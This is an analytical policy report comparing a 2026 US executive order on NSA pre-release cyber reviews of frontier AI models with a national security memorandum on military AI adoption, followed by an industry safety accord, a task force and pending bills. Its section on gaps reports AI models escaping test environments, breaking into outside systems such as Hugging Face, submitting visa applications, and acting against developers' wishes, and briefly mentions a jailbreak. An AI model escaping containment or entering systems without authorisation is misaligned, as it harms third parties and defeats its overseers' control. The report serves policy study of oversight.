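It is also hard to reconcile with the exclusion of Anthropic, which removes one of the few frontier developers from the list. Horowitz asks how losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company will benefit the United States. The Pentagon can answer that it has agreements with eight others, and that a supplier it does not trust adds little to its choices.

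### Contracts since June

Neither the termination rule nor the waiver clause requires agencies to announce their decisions, so an agency could end a contract or grant a waiver without the public finding out. The most prominent possible waiver is for the NSA's use of Mythos. Breaking Defense reported in June that the NSA was using the model and that the memorandum allowed a waiver for it, but did not establish that the NSA had formally granted one. The NSA had reportedly begun using Mythos in April, before the waiver clause existed.

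The exclusion of Anthropic also predates the memorandum. The Pentagon reaffirmed it on June 3, two days before Trump signed NSPM-11 (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). Shanahan thought that if the government lost in court, it could use the memorandum to try to cancel Anthropic's contracts again. Tillipman thought such an attempt was unlikely to succeed legally.

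After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised other contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor might do so even where the exclusion does not apply, because removing one model may be cheaper than proving that no military work depends on it.

A separate executive order, signed by Trump on November 20, has since added duties for all federal contractors, including AI companies. Crowell & Moring report that contractors must immediately tell the White House and the contracting agency when Congress asks about their work with the executive branch. They must also follow instructions to withhold communications that officials consider privileged. This could make it harder for Congress to learn from contractors how agencies are applying NSPM-11's terms.

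## How do the two instruments fit together?

Order 14409 covers the weeks before a developer shares a powerful model with outside partners, while NSPM-11 covers what happens when a military or intelligence agency wants to use one. No clause connects the two stages. In practice, the main link is the NSA, which has a leading part in the review and is also an eager customer.

### The texts side by side

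| | Order 14409 | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Protect computer systems against AI-assisted attacks, and let officials examine the most cyber-capable models early | Get the newest models to military and intelligence staff, on terms that keep the government in control |
| Addressees | No formal list; tasks for the Treasury, War, Homeland Security and other offices | Fifteen officials, from the Secretary of State to the Director of the FBI |
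| Commerce Department | Consulting part, through NIST | Not an addressee |
| Who decides | Director of the NSA, on which models are covered | Agency heads, on what to buy and whose contracts to end |
| What a company gives | Up to 30 days' access to a covered model, and cooperation in choosing partners | A system it cannot switch off or change without approval, and conduct in line with the four pillars |
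| What a company gets | Confidentiality and security protections, and a say in who gets the model early | Government business and, if it is willing, help against theft and attack |
| If it declines | No penalty in the order | No contract, or the loss of existing ones after a repeated pattern |
| What is secret | The benchmark, the threshold and, so far, the framework | The annex; agencies need not announce waivers or terminations |

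NSPM-11 is not addressed to the Secretary of Commerce, and its subject does not explain the omission. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), which Trump signed on June 12, is about protecting national security systems from cyberattack, and it lists the Secretary of Commerce as an addressee. Commerce also houses the government's model testers and can restrict exports, a power it used against Anthropic that same day.

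The NSA can still assess a company's models if the company declines the order's review, because the NSA's benchmark is for AI models in general, not just those whose developers volunteer. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," wrote Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, in a post quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026).

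Koopman is right about the text, but the label does little by itself. The NSA normally needs a developer's help to test an unreleased model. Without that help, it will usually label a model only after the release, too late for an early review. The label could still matter outside the order, for instance as evidence for an export restriction.

Declining the review might also put government contracts at risk, though the argument for this is weak. Agencies can end contracts over a repeated pattern of conduct inconsistent with NSPM-11's policies, which include maintaining "deep, proactive partnerships with industry". An official might argue that a developer who always refuses the review is a bad partner. But that policy governs agencies' conduct, and its purpose is to get models to government staff, which developers can help with without joining the review. Still, the government can end almost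 any contract for convenience, so a developer with large Pentagon sales would probably not want to risk refusing.

### Where they meet

The Director of the NSA decides which models the order covers. Under NSPM-11, the Director also helps write the government's standard methods for testing AI and its strategy for managing AI risks, and security partnerships with companies go through the NSA's AI Security Center.

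Two White House officials, the President's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, also have a role in both instruments. Under the order, the NSA's Director must consult them about the threshold for covered models. Under NSPM-11, they review the testing methods that the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence submit. They are therefore well placed to notice if the NSA measures the same ability differently when it examines a model than when it wants to use one.

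The two texts also offer developers different kinds of security help. Under the order, the government promises to protect a model while it has it. Under NSPM-11, it offers to help developers protect the model on their own computers. A law-firm analysis on Mondaq compares NSPM-11's partnerships with the order's clearinghouse because both are voluntary. But the clearinghouse deals with flaws in all kinds of software, while the partnerships are meant to stop thieves and attackers from reaching the AI itself.

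A developer could be dealing with the NSA about a review, a contract and a security partnership in the same month. In the one sentence of NSPM-11 that might apply, Trump tells agencies to "coordinate and deconflict engagements with industry partners when practicable". That sentence comes at the end of the clause on security partnerships, so it may not cover the executive order's review.

The review also lets officials get to know a model that agencies must then adopt "without delay". NSPM-11 directs agencies to close the gap between the AI available to the public and the AI available to national security staff, and the review's month-long head start should help.

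It would help only in part, because the order's benchmark measures how well a model can attack computers. An agency that wants to summarise intercepted messages with the model needs to know how often the model makes things up, and the benchmark is a poor guide to that. The order also makes the government's access subject to limits on use, so reviewers may not be free to share everything they learn.

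GPT-5.6 suggests that showing officials a model early does not yet lead to quick federal adoption. DiMolfetta reports that OpenAI showed officials the model before its launch, but federal customers did not get it through the company's government-approved enterprise service until August, the month after its public release. This evidence is limited, because NSPM-11's faster buying procedures were not yet due and the model arrived on an ordinary federal service rather than a classified network.

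### One model, followed through both

Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to trusted partners on December 1, 2026, and suspects that the NSA will class it as covered. The table marks whether each step comes from the text of the order or memorandum, from reported practice, or from inference.

| When | What can happen | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Any time during development | The developer asks whether the model is covered | Text |
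| Probably October | It asks once the model is nearly finished, as officials reportedly advised in August | Inference from reported practice |
| November 1 | Government access can begin | Text |
| November | The developer and the government choose partners together | Text |
| November | The developer proposes some of its customers, and officials clear them | Inference from the government's court index |
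| December 1 | Partners get the model, even if the review has produced no result | Text, which sets no condition |
| About December 14 | The public gets the model, if the interval matches GPT-5.6's 13 days | Inference from reported practice |
| November or later | An agency with a suitable contract starts using the model on a classified network | Inference from NSPM-11 |

The review that the order describes can start no earlier than November 1, because that is thirty days before the partners' date. The developer could still show officials the model sooner under a separate arrangement, such as a testing agreement with CAISI.

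A slow agency could disrupt the schedule most at the first step, because officials have no deadline for their answer. If the NSA answered on November 10, only 21 days would remain before December 1. The developer could then postpone the partners' access, or keep to that date and give the government less time with the model. Companies outside the August briefings would also have had trouble planning for this. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House announced the framework was complete but would not disclose when companies would start using it.

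The order's wording suggests that the government is itself a trusted partner, since its 30 days come before the release to "other trusted partners". There is some precedent for this, as Lutnick allowed access for government agencies as well as companies when he partly relaxed the controls on Mythos 5 in June. So an intelligence agency might examine the model in November and receive it again in December as a partner.

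The public release date is the least certain, because the order leaves it to the developer. OpenAI promised GPT-6 Astra to paying customers within days of giving it to selected organisations, whereas Anthropic did not release the first Mythos to the public.

Classified use does not depend on any of these dates. An agency needs a contract that meets NSPM-11's terms, a way to run the model on a secure network, and tests of whether it works there. If the developer is one of the eight companies with existing agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks, officials might be able to add the new model quickly, and the phrase "without delay" would give them a reason to start in November. Any other company would first have to negotiate an agreement.

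Neither document makes the review a condition for classified use. In principle, the Army could run a model on a classified network before the NSA has decided whether the model is covered.

### Does the review slow adoption?

David Sacks called the cut from 90 days to 30 a "game changer" because developers could now take part "without delaying new model releases". A developer that would have spent November on its own safety tests anyway would face no delay, but one whose model was ready for partners on November 1 would be delayed by a month.

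Either way, the review delays access for the partners and the public. National security staff can start work on the model during the review if they have a contract for it, so the order conflicts less with NSPM-11 than one might expect. A review even narrows the gap between public and government AI, because the public gets the model later.

The clearest conflict so far came from Commerce's export controls, which are separate from both instruments. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, reported on June 24 that some NSA staff had lost access to Mythos 5, one of the most capable cyber models. Commerce had sent Anthropic its export-control letter a week after Trump told agencies to make such models broadly available.

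NSPM-11's ban on off switches would not have helped, because it applies to a "commercial entity or adversary" that could cut off a system, and this time the cause was another part of the government. The memorandum gave Commerce no instructions, so it did not require the department to ask what the NSA would lose. The administration has since lifted the restrictions.

### The NSA as examiner, user and operator

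The NSA now has at least six roles that bear on frontier models:

- It sets the threshold for covered models and decides which ones meet it.
- It helps examine models whose developers volunteer them.
- It uses frontier models in its own work.
- It gathers intelligence from foreign networks, and its Director also leads US Cyber Command, which carries out military cyber operations.
- It offers developers help in protecting their models.
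- It can issue emergency directives to protect national security systems.

The emergency power comes from NSPM-12. If a national security system faces a substantial threat, the NSA's Director may order the agency that owns it to take "any lawful action" to protect it, even if a contractor runs the system. If the NSA found a dangerous flaw in a model the Army was using in such a system, it could therefore probably make the Army disconnect the model, but under Order 14409 it could not make the developer postpone the release.

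There are good reasons to give the NSA so much of this work. It knows which kinds of attack matter, has staff who can carry them out, and can use what it learns to protect classified networks. The Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that Anthropic had been working with US agencies to test for weaknesses in classified systems.

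Senator Mark Warner gave a more dramatic account at a hearing on June 11, saying that Mythos had needed only hours to break into "almost all" of the government's classified systems. Warner named General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and Cyber Command, as his source. The NSA declined to comment. Breaking into systems goes further than finding weaknesses in them, so Warner's version needs some caution. On either account, the NSA has an urgent defensive use for the models it judges.

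The same agency also has offensive uses for them. DiMolfetta cites a New York Times report that the NSA is experimenting with Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well it finds weaknesses in networks in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

This creates conflicts that neither June document resolves. For example, an NSA analyst might use a model to find a flaw in software that both American hospitals and a foreign army depend on. The defenders would want to report the flaw to Gold Eagle so that the software's maker could repair it, while the people who gather foreign intelligence might want it left unrepaired.

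The threshold creates another conflict because a lower one would bring more models into the review, and an agency that wants to use those models gains from seeing more of them early. In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wants "access to all the models" and intends to use it. The remark does not show that the NSA has set the threshold too low, and outsiders cannot check because the threshold is secret. DiMolfetta also points out that "access" could mean several things, from using a company's ordinary service to testing a model on classified networks.

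Merve Hickok, who leads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, objects that an intelligence agency will also help decide which outside organisations get the most capable models first. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) contrasts this with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where regulators publish criteria and keep records that courts and independent experts can eventually examine. Order 14409 requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives Congress's audit office no role. Hickok would have preferred a public standard built on CAISI's existing work.

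The comparison with drugs is limited because the NSA does not approve models, and developers may release them without its permission. Hickok also doubts that foreign governments would trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use. That would be a serious problem for American exporters if "covered" came to serve as a certificate, but under the order it means only that a model is good at hacking, not that it is safe.

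Vinh Nguyen, the former NSA official who assessed NSPM-11, offers some of the strongest support for an outside check. He argued on a Lawfare podcast that evaluation should be independent and that the debate needs more voices from outside the frontier developers and the government. Kosiba responds to worries about misuse by saying that a human will always "double-, triple-check" that the NSA's use of AI complies with the law. This addresses unlawful surveillance but does little about the conflicts between the agency's roles, because every choice the agency makes in them could be legal.

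### A supplier the Pentagon bars and the NSA uses

Anthropic is the hardest case to explain when reading the two documents together. The Pentagon excludes it as a supply chain risk, and Hickok quotes a post in which Pete Hegseth said his department had kicked the company out of its building "forever". Yet the NSA, which is part of that department, kept working with Anthropic after Hegseth moved against the company in March, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Anthropic's Mythos was also a main reason for the review that the NSA now helps run.

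The government can bar a company and still have reason to ask for its models. If it distrusts a supplier, it has more reason to examine the supplier's products, especially if other people will use them. NSPM-11 seems to allow for this, because its waiver can cover "test and evaluation arrangements".

A review under the order may not need a waiver. The termination rule applies to contracts with suppliers, and a developer that lends the NSA a model for 30 days is not necessarily selling anything. The agency would be more likely to need a waiver if it paid for the model or kept using it after the review.

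The NSA's use of Mythos is harder to reconcile with the exclusion. If Anthropic is too risky a supplier for the military, it is odd for a military agency to try the company's most powerful hacking tool on military networks. The government could reply that a small, closely supervised experiment is safer than depending on Claude across the armed forces. The distinction is reasonable, but it implies that officials can manage the risk, which weakens the case for a broad exclusion.

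The arrangement is lopsided for Anthropic, which is expected to show its best models early to a government whose military mostly refuses to buy them. The company still has a strong reason to cooperate, because Lutnick can bring back the export controls if it breaks its June commitments.

### Are they a package?

The closest thing to an official link between the June order and NSPM-11 is still the White House fact sheet on the memorandum, which lists the order among Trump's earlier steps on AI. DiMolfetta describes the NSA's talks with developers as part of carrying out "new White House directives", but none of the remarks he quotes from Kosiba connects the two. The unpublished framework or the classified annex might connect them.

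NSPM-12 gives a better idea of how the White House links documents it wants to work together. It calls for a report on secure cloud services and requires officials to coordinate that report with the computing plan under NSPM-11, citing NSPM-11 by number, title and date. It also cites several executive orders but not Order 14409, even though that order had given an urgent task ten days earlier to the Committee on National Security Systems, which NSPM-12 reorganises.

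The three-day gap between the order and the memorandum is weaker evidence that they were planned as a package than it first appears. Trump was due to sign the order on May 21, which would have put the two fifteen days apart, and fewer people might then have read them as a pair. The signed order was also nearly identical to the May draft, so officials do not seem to have reworked it to match NSPM-11.

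The two instruments share aims, which supports reading them as one coherent policy, but those aims are broad enough to fit most of what this White House has published on AI. The order's opening section praises faster adoption of AI "across government and industry" and promises rapid use of "the best and most secure technology", wording that would fit easily into NSPM-11. In his half of Nguyen and Horowitz's assessment, Nguyen argues that the memorandum treats speed and safeguards as requirements that go together, and one could describe the order the same way. The Mondaq analysis connects the two mainly by method, describing them as part of a continued effort to set AI policy through executive action.

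Klare sees a shift to a "cautious, custodial stance". His best evidence is the contrast with Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which treated AI as a race with China and called for removing regulatory barriers. Executive Order 14409 is clearly more cautious than that plan, because it invites the government to examine models before release.

NSPM-11 fits Klare's description less well. Small Wars Journal and EPIC both read it as a move away from caution, partly because they compare it with Biden's rules, while Klare compares it with Trump's. "Custodial" is the more accurate of his two words for the two documents. Both increase government scrutiny of frontier models, but NSPM-11's firmest new restraints apply to suppliers, and it leaves limits on the government itself largely to future policies.

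The history best supports a third reading, that the order and the memorandum responded to separate problems. Mythos prompted the order, while the memorandum grew out of the wish to adopt AI faster and, most experts think, the contract dispute with Anthropic. Leicht's *Locked Down* says control over AI policy is passing to the intelligence agencies through "mad executive scrambles" more than by design. It concerns limits on access to frontier models, not NSPM-11, but the cancelled signing in May fits the description well.

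The order and the memorandum have separate origins, but they overlap in practice because the NSA is carrying out large parts of both and dealing with the same few companies. A developer that is discussing both a 30-day review and a classified contract with the agency may hesitate to push back on the review while it hopes to win the contract.

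## Which risks do the June instruments leave out, and what now covers them?

The review under Order 14409 tests only for hacking risks, and only shortly before a developer shares a model with outside partners. It does not test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or whether it will act against its developer's wishes, as several models did in the summer and fall of 2026. It also does not cover models that a company uses only internally. NSPM-11 does not fill these gaps, because its safety rules apply only to AI that national security agencies use. The broadest response so far is a short accord that six companies signed in September, which is not legally binding.

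### What the test measures

The order's benchmark measures only "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models", according to the text published in the Federal Register. If a model were mediocre at hacking but could guide an untrained person through growing a dangerous virus, the NSA could not properly class it as covered, even if officials were worried about it.

The gap may be smaller in practice. Frontier models are general-purpose, so the best ones at hacking are often among the best at biology too, and they would enter the review for their hacking skills. But the order does not tell reviewers to test them for anything besides hacking. CAISI can look at other national security risks under its own agreements with developers, which are also voluntary.

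Models that stay inside a company are a bigger omission. The 30-day window depends on a planned release to trusted partners, so it does not apply to a model the developer does not plan to share.

This matters more as companies use AI to build AI. In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). A model that writes its successor's training code could introduce a flaw or be stolen months before anyone sets a release date. Neither June text would require the company to tell the government that such a model exists.

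De Mooy also points out that the benchmark scores individual models, while many risks come from several AI agents working together, sharing memory and using each other's results. This gap is harder to close. For example, an agent that reads a company's email and another that makes payments might each pass a test alone, but an attacker who tricks the first could use it to direct the second. De Mooy wants reviewers to look at which tools and data the whole system can reach, and to hold whoever assembles it accountable. She accepts that the review does not have to solve this problem, but thinks it should acknowledge it.

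What a model can do also differs from what it will do. A hacking benchmark normally measures how well a model attacks when told to. If two models with the same score each found an unintended way onto the internet, one might take it and the other might not, and the score would not show which.

### The models that got out

Developers test models for dangerous skills in closed environments that are meant to have no route to other people's computers. In July, OpenAI models escaped one of these environments and broke into Hugging Face. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Meta had also disclosed a testing incident.

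These cases are a fair test of the June texts because they happened during testing, with no criminal or foreign spy in control. The table lists the provisions that come closest to applying.

| Provision | What it does | Would it have applied? |
|---|---|---|
| Order, section 2 | Improves federal cyber defences and creates the clearinghouse for software flaws | Not to the developer, though it could help repair a flaw that a model had used |
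| Order, section 3 | Lets developers offer covered models for review before release | No duty, and a model can escape long before the review starts |
| Order, section 4 | Gives priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers | Doubtful, because the hacking laws generally require intent |
| NSPM-11, section 2(c) | Requires the AI that agencies adopt to be controllable | Only if an agency had adopted the model, and then the duty would fall on the agency |
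| NSPM-11, section 4(c) | Offers security partnerships to willing companies | No duty, though a joint exercise might expose a weak test environment |
| NSPM-11, section 5(d) | Tells agencies to prioritise research on reliable and controllable AI | No duty on developers, though they might use the results |

Neither the order nor the memorandum would have required a company to prevent a model's escape, stop the test or report what had happened. Section 4 of the order comes closest to a penalty, but it may not apply if a model breaks into someone else's server during a practice exercise, because the developer probably did not intend the break-in. The server's owner might sue for negligence, but that claim would not rely on the order.

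NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response" but never uses the term, and the definition would not have helped much either. In the text published by the White House, it covers AI systems that perform worse or lose data, including through malfunctions and attacks. A model that breaks out of a test doesn't fit this definition well, because it may be performing better than its developer wanted.

In the administration's defence, officials drafted the order in May in response to Mythos, before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. That defence is weaker for the August framework, which the White House finalised weeks after rogue agents had breached companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). But the agencies could not have gone much further than the order's cyber test without a new instruction from Trump.

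A wider government test might not have prevented the escapes either. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, people inside the company foresaw trouble, but no one could make the executives act.

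Government testing also adds another place from which a model could escape, because the NSA has to let a model attack something to measure its hacking ability. The high-security environments and detailed logs described in the leaks about the framework are sensible precautions, but they don't guarantee containment, since the developers had also intended their own environments to be closed.

### The accord of September 29

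Trump's main response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he and six company leaders signed on September 29. The six were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord, which Trump published on Truth Social, has one page of text and one of signatures.

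Mascellino reports that under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
2. A team inside the company checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
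3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

As written, the accord covers most of what the June order leaves out. It names biological risk, and it applies during training, so a company cannot wait until release to start monitoring a model. It also directly addresses models that break into systems nobody told them to enter. If the Times report is accurate, the fourth layer might have helped at OpenAI, because a board committee that receives warnings directly can overrule executives who ignore them.

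The weakness is who does the checking. The company runs the first two layers, its own directors sit in the fourth, and the government has no role in any of them. The accord is also too short to define an adequate control.

Large companies already have a similar arrangement for their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee of the board. But for publicly traded companies, federal law requires the outside audit and the independent committee, and auditors follow published standards. AI auditors have no comparable standards, so a company could choose an undemanding auditor and still keep its promise. The signers agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, which could eventually help.

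Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution, and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. "Morally binding" is accurate, since the accord creates no new regulatory requirement. A company that breaks it risks embarrassment and the President's anger, and Anthropic's experience in June suggests that his anger can do real harm.

The one possible legal consequence is a case brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies that deceive consumers and has done so when companies broke their published privacy promises. A signer that falsely claimed to have outside audits might face a similar case. That would punish the false claim without creating a duty to have good controls.

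The people who signed or promoted the accord disagreed about what it had achieved. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to Trump. The text is consistent with both views, since it states that turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense.

On the same day, Trump signed *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Agencies are to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official communications, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026).

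The legal definition stays the same because it is set by statute (15 U.S.C. § 9401), which a President cannot amend. NSPM-11 relies on that definition, so its scope has not changed either. Trump has asked Congress to write the new term into law. For now, the change mostly creates confusion, because federal documents can use "superintelligence" to mean any AI, while researchers use it for AI that far exceeds human abilities.

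### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal AI policy and named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other leading members:

- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC;
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic;
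- Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management.

Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

Trump gave the Super Intelligence Force a broad mandate to keep America in the lead and protect the interests of all Americans. It is supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

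At its first official meeting, on October 15, the Force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The members also agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the President's science advisers. It is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other dual-use applications; and "model control and accountability". The order's benchmark leaves out the last two, so the administration has at least recognised those gaps. The members did not discuss any new laws or rules.

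Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross will also run a working group on the September accord, which gives the government a way to follow up on a pledge in which it otherwise has no role. Michael will build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. A jailbreak, such as the one Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5, is a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards.

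The reporting system would fill the clearest gap in the June texts, neither of which requires a company to report an escape. The Force's leaders had already warned AI companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated. Their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. An escape like that has little to do with the hacking skill the NSA measures, but the government would want to know about it.

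It is unclear what the leaders would do to a company that reported late, because no general rule requires companies to report. They could threaten its federal contracts or ask Commerce to use export controls again. The warning therefore resembles the June review, which companies can legally refuse but have reason to fear the consequences of refusing.

There is no public sign that the Force has taken over any task that Trump set in June. The NSA still decides which models are covered, and none of the Force's four leaders runs the NSA, CISA or the Commerce Department. But the Force and the June tasks overlap a lot in people and subjects. Bessent's department helps lead the review and leads the clearinghouse, and Kupor's office has hiring tasks under both June texts. Clayton shares responsibility for NSPM-11's strategy on AI risk, which was due on October 3, the day before Trump announced the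 Force.

That strategy covers AI that national security agencies use, while the new report seems to cover AI more generally. Officials could still get two accounts of the same cyber risks. It would be more useful for the Force to recommend extending the order's benchmark to biology and to models used internally. Its reported mandate doesn't prevent that, but Trump would have to amend the order to make the change.

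### The bills in Congress

Only Congress can create a general duty for AI developers, and by early December 2026 it had not enacted any of the main bills. The bills differ widely, even in the problems they address.

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act is the closest to a conventional regulatory law. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released it as a bipartisan draft in June (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). De Mooy writes that it would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems. It identifies these systems by a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

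That threshold has the strengths and weaknesses of any limit based on size, but it does not depend on the type of danger, so it would apply equally to a model strong in biology and one strong in hacking.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes much further. In November, the magazine Reason objected mainly that the ban would catch existing systems, because it covers AI with certain "precursor" traits as well as superintelligence (*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, 2026).

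| Bill | What it would require | Gaps in the June texts it would address | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems | Dangers other than hacking; internal use, if the duties start before release | Bipartisan draft from June; not enacted |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | The Commerce Department must tell congressional leaders and committees when it receives a report of a serious incident | Secrecy about escapes | Not enacted |
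| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A ban on superintelligent AI and systems with precursor traits, a pause on advanced AI development, and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Internal use and loss of control, by stopping the development of such models | Introduced in September; not enacted |

The incident bill is the most modest. As De Mooy describes it, the bill places a duty on the Commerce Department once someone has reported an incident. The bill would work best alongside a rule requiring companies to report incidents, or with the system Michael is building.

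All three bills will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. The Force's 120 days end almost six weeks after that date, so any recommendation for a law would go to the next Congress. Casar has already said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, should be a priority in that Congress.

### Promises or a statute

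The administration defends voluntary agreements first by pointing to the race for AI leadership. Trump opens Order 14409 by crediting America's lead to innovation and refusing to "stifle" it with "overly burdensome regulation". Agreements are also more practical, since six companies could sign one in an afternoon and can revise it more easily than Congress can revise a statute.

The administration has proposed its own legislative framework for AI, which would override state AI laws and create no new regulatory bodies, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). OpenAI has proposed almost the opposite approach to state laws. Its blueprint, published the week Trump signed the order, would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, according to Khan. If Congress overrode state laws without creating comparable federal duties, companies' own promises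 would matter even more.

The best evidence for the voluntary approach is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed their failures although neither June text required them to. Without those disclosures, the public might know very little about the escapes. But the companies decided what to disclose and when, and outsiders cannot tell how many incidents they did not disclose. The Force's threat about late reports suggests that officials are not satisfied with voluntary disclosure.

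Critics want binding rules for both companies and officials. "A transparency obligation that carries no consequence is a suggestion," De Mooy writes. She wants consequences for the government too. If reviewers failed to publish the required figures, they would have to notify Congress or an inspector general, and repeated failures would end the review's authority unless Congress renewed it. The Federation of American Scientists similarly argues that people should be given evidence they can verify, rather than having to trust institutions' claims about AI.

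*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes one of the stricter alternatives, treating AI more like nuclear material and dangerous pathogens. NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each level would require certain safeguards. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, much as Pentagon staff work in weapons factories, and companies that hid known risks would face penalties.

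This proposal would cover almost everything that the June review misses, including models in internal use, because an examiner inside the company would not have to wait for a release. The hazard levels would be difficult to set, because nobody can measure how likely a model is to act against its developer's wishes as reliably as a nuclear regulator can weigh the material in a building. The six months allowed for publishing the levels seems optimistic, since the agencies needed two months for the order's cyber review alone, and hacking is one of the easier dangers to measure.

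Congress could start with duties that do not depend on such measurements. It could require companies to report escapes within a fixed time, keep records of powerful models in internal use, and give an outside auditor access to the reports and records. A reporting duty would add little to what companies have already promised in the accord or what the Force has warned them to do. A fixed deadline would also protect them from officials who later decide that a report came too late.
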